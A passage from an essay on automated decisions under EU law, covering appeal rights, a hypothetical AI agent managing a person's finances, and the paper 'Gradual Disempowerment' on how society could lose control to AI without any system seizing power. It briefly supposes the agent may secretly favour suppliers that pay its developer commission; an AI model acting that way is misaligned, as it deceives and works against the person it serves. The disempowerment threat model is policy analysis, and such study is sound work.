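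Others would balance the interests in proportion to what is at stake, much as Article 52(1) of the Charter does. They would let software refuse a customer a phone contract costing 10 euros a month if the customer could ask for a review, but would demand far more before software could take away somebody's home. This approach can take the waiting mother into account, and it focuses human effort where mistakes do the most damage.

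But the result depends on who does the balancing and what they measure, and it easily favours the side that has figures. The European Commission's staff recognised that postponing the high-risk AI rules could delay the protection of fundamental rights. They weighed this against the risk that companies would have to apply the rules before the technical standards were ready, which would restrict their freedom to conduct a business, and concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". They had estimated the companies' extra costs at 68 to 204 million euros a year, but not how many people would suffer from unsafe or unfair systems in the meantime.

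A third group would automate by default and give people a strong right of appeal. Most applicants would get a fast answer, and officials would spend their time on people who have something to add to the file. Applicants wouldn't have to discuss their personal circumstances with an official if they didn't want to. To be strong, the appeal would need to be free, have a deadline, and be decided by someone who can change the result. For benefits, the office could also pay provisionally while a plausible appeal is pending, so that it gains nothing by delaying.

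This arrangement does little for the 350 people who never complain. It could also weaken over time, because officials who no longer handle ordinary cases may lose the experience they need for difficult appeals. The opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff and then hired them as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that had replaced them. It cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 companies will rehire 30 per cent of employees replaced by AI. A benefits office might be unable to rehire its former officials because they have retired.

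For decisions that apply a fixed rule to undisputed facts, automation with a strong right of appeal seems the best of these arrangements, as long as that right is part of the guaranteed minimum. A government that can weigh the right against its budget every year will be tempted to cut it, because few voters expect to need an appeal.

### Handing choices to an AI agent

Individuals, like organisations, delegate decisions to software. Suppose Katja gives an AI agent access to her accounts and lets it choose her energy supplier, dispute her bills and apply for credit. This is an exercise of autonomy, because she has chosen not to spend her evenings comparing tariffs. It may also increase her agency. If a credit bureau wrongly lists a phone bill as unpaid, the agent can find the error in the bureau's explanation and request a correction the same night. People who struggle with forms could benefit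 even more.

Katja could also lose autonomy without noticing. After three years she may not know what she pays for or why. The agent's suggestions may have changed what she wants, and she may be unable to tell whether the agent favours suppliers that pay its developer a commission. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's freedom does not include selling himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. Katja's arrangement is nothing like slavery, mainly because she can end it.

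To end a delegation to an AI agent, a person must be able to undo what the agent has done as well as switch it off. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, but this right is no use if the agent first mentions the loan a month later. The person must also know enough to judge whether the agent has served them well. A plain monthly summary would help, as would making some of the decisions themselves.

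Finally, she needs something to go back to, such as a bank branch, a telephone line or a form that a person can fill in. Whether these still exist depends largely on other people. Suppose a city's advice counter serves 20,000 visitors a year at a cost of 200,000 euros, or 10 euros per visitor. If 19,500 of them switch to agents, the cost rises to 400 euros per visitor, and the city closes the counter. Everyone who switched had a good reason and did not mean to close it, but the other 500 have lost their access to a person, and the 19,500 can no longer switch back.

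### Many small delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose control in a similar way, without any AI system trying to seize power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI takes over most of that work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want.

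They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Human officials can also refuse an order they consider wrong, whereas software under the government's control would carry it out.

Competition drives the replacement of people by AI. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government can save money by replacing officials with software that works day and night. People and companies also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it easier to replace more people. Nobody has to intend the outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues think could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

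Appeals to the benefits office could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every applicant has an agent that contests every refusal, which is sensible when they lose nothing by complaining. The office receives 10,000 complaints and needs 5,000 hours to review them. Even if it could find the time, at the earlier success rates 575 decisions would be wrong after review, more than with no review at all. Only 100 people would still be wrongly refused, but 475 others would get money they weren't entitled to. The office would probably use software to decide the appeals instead, and all applicants would lose the human reviewer.

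*Gradual Disempowerment* includes mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among its possible remedies, but treats such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable the automation that a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade the rule, and countries without the rule may get richer. The paper also suggests developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and remain competitive. But the flood of complaints shows that delegates can strengthen each individual's position and still overwhelm the institution they appeal to. Kulveit and colleagues accept that making it easier for people to influence institutions isn't enough, and that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

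In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out resistance and considers only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so they are unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

European experience partly supports this objection. Uber drivers, Dutch civil society groups and the woman in the SCHUFA case all fought automated decisions with at least some success. But each had a particular refusal, suspension or programme to fight. It is harder to organise without such a target, as when 19,500 people stop visiting an advice counter. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make resistance more difficult. The increased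 conflict and sudden changes of direction that Jedlička predicts could leave people with more control or less.

Another objection is that delegation often increases collective control. Voters delegate to parliaments and workers to unions, and both groups gain power as a result. This works because they can replace their representatives, who therefore have reason to listen. An AI agent's developer has a similar reason only if customers can easily move to another agent and take their records and instructions with them. A law that guaranteed this would deal with part of the problem, but it would not restore in-person services that have closed.

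*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and historical comparisons and does not measure how much influence people have already lost. It suggests measures that others could use, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. The claim that ordinary people could lose the means to deal with an office themselves is much more modest than the claim about extinction, and much easier to check. A city could ask a few dozen residents each year to apply for housing support without an agent, and record how many succeed and how long it takes them.
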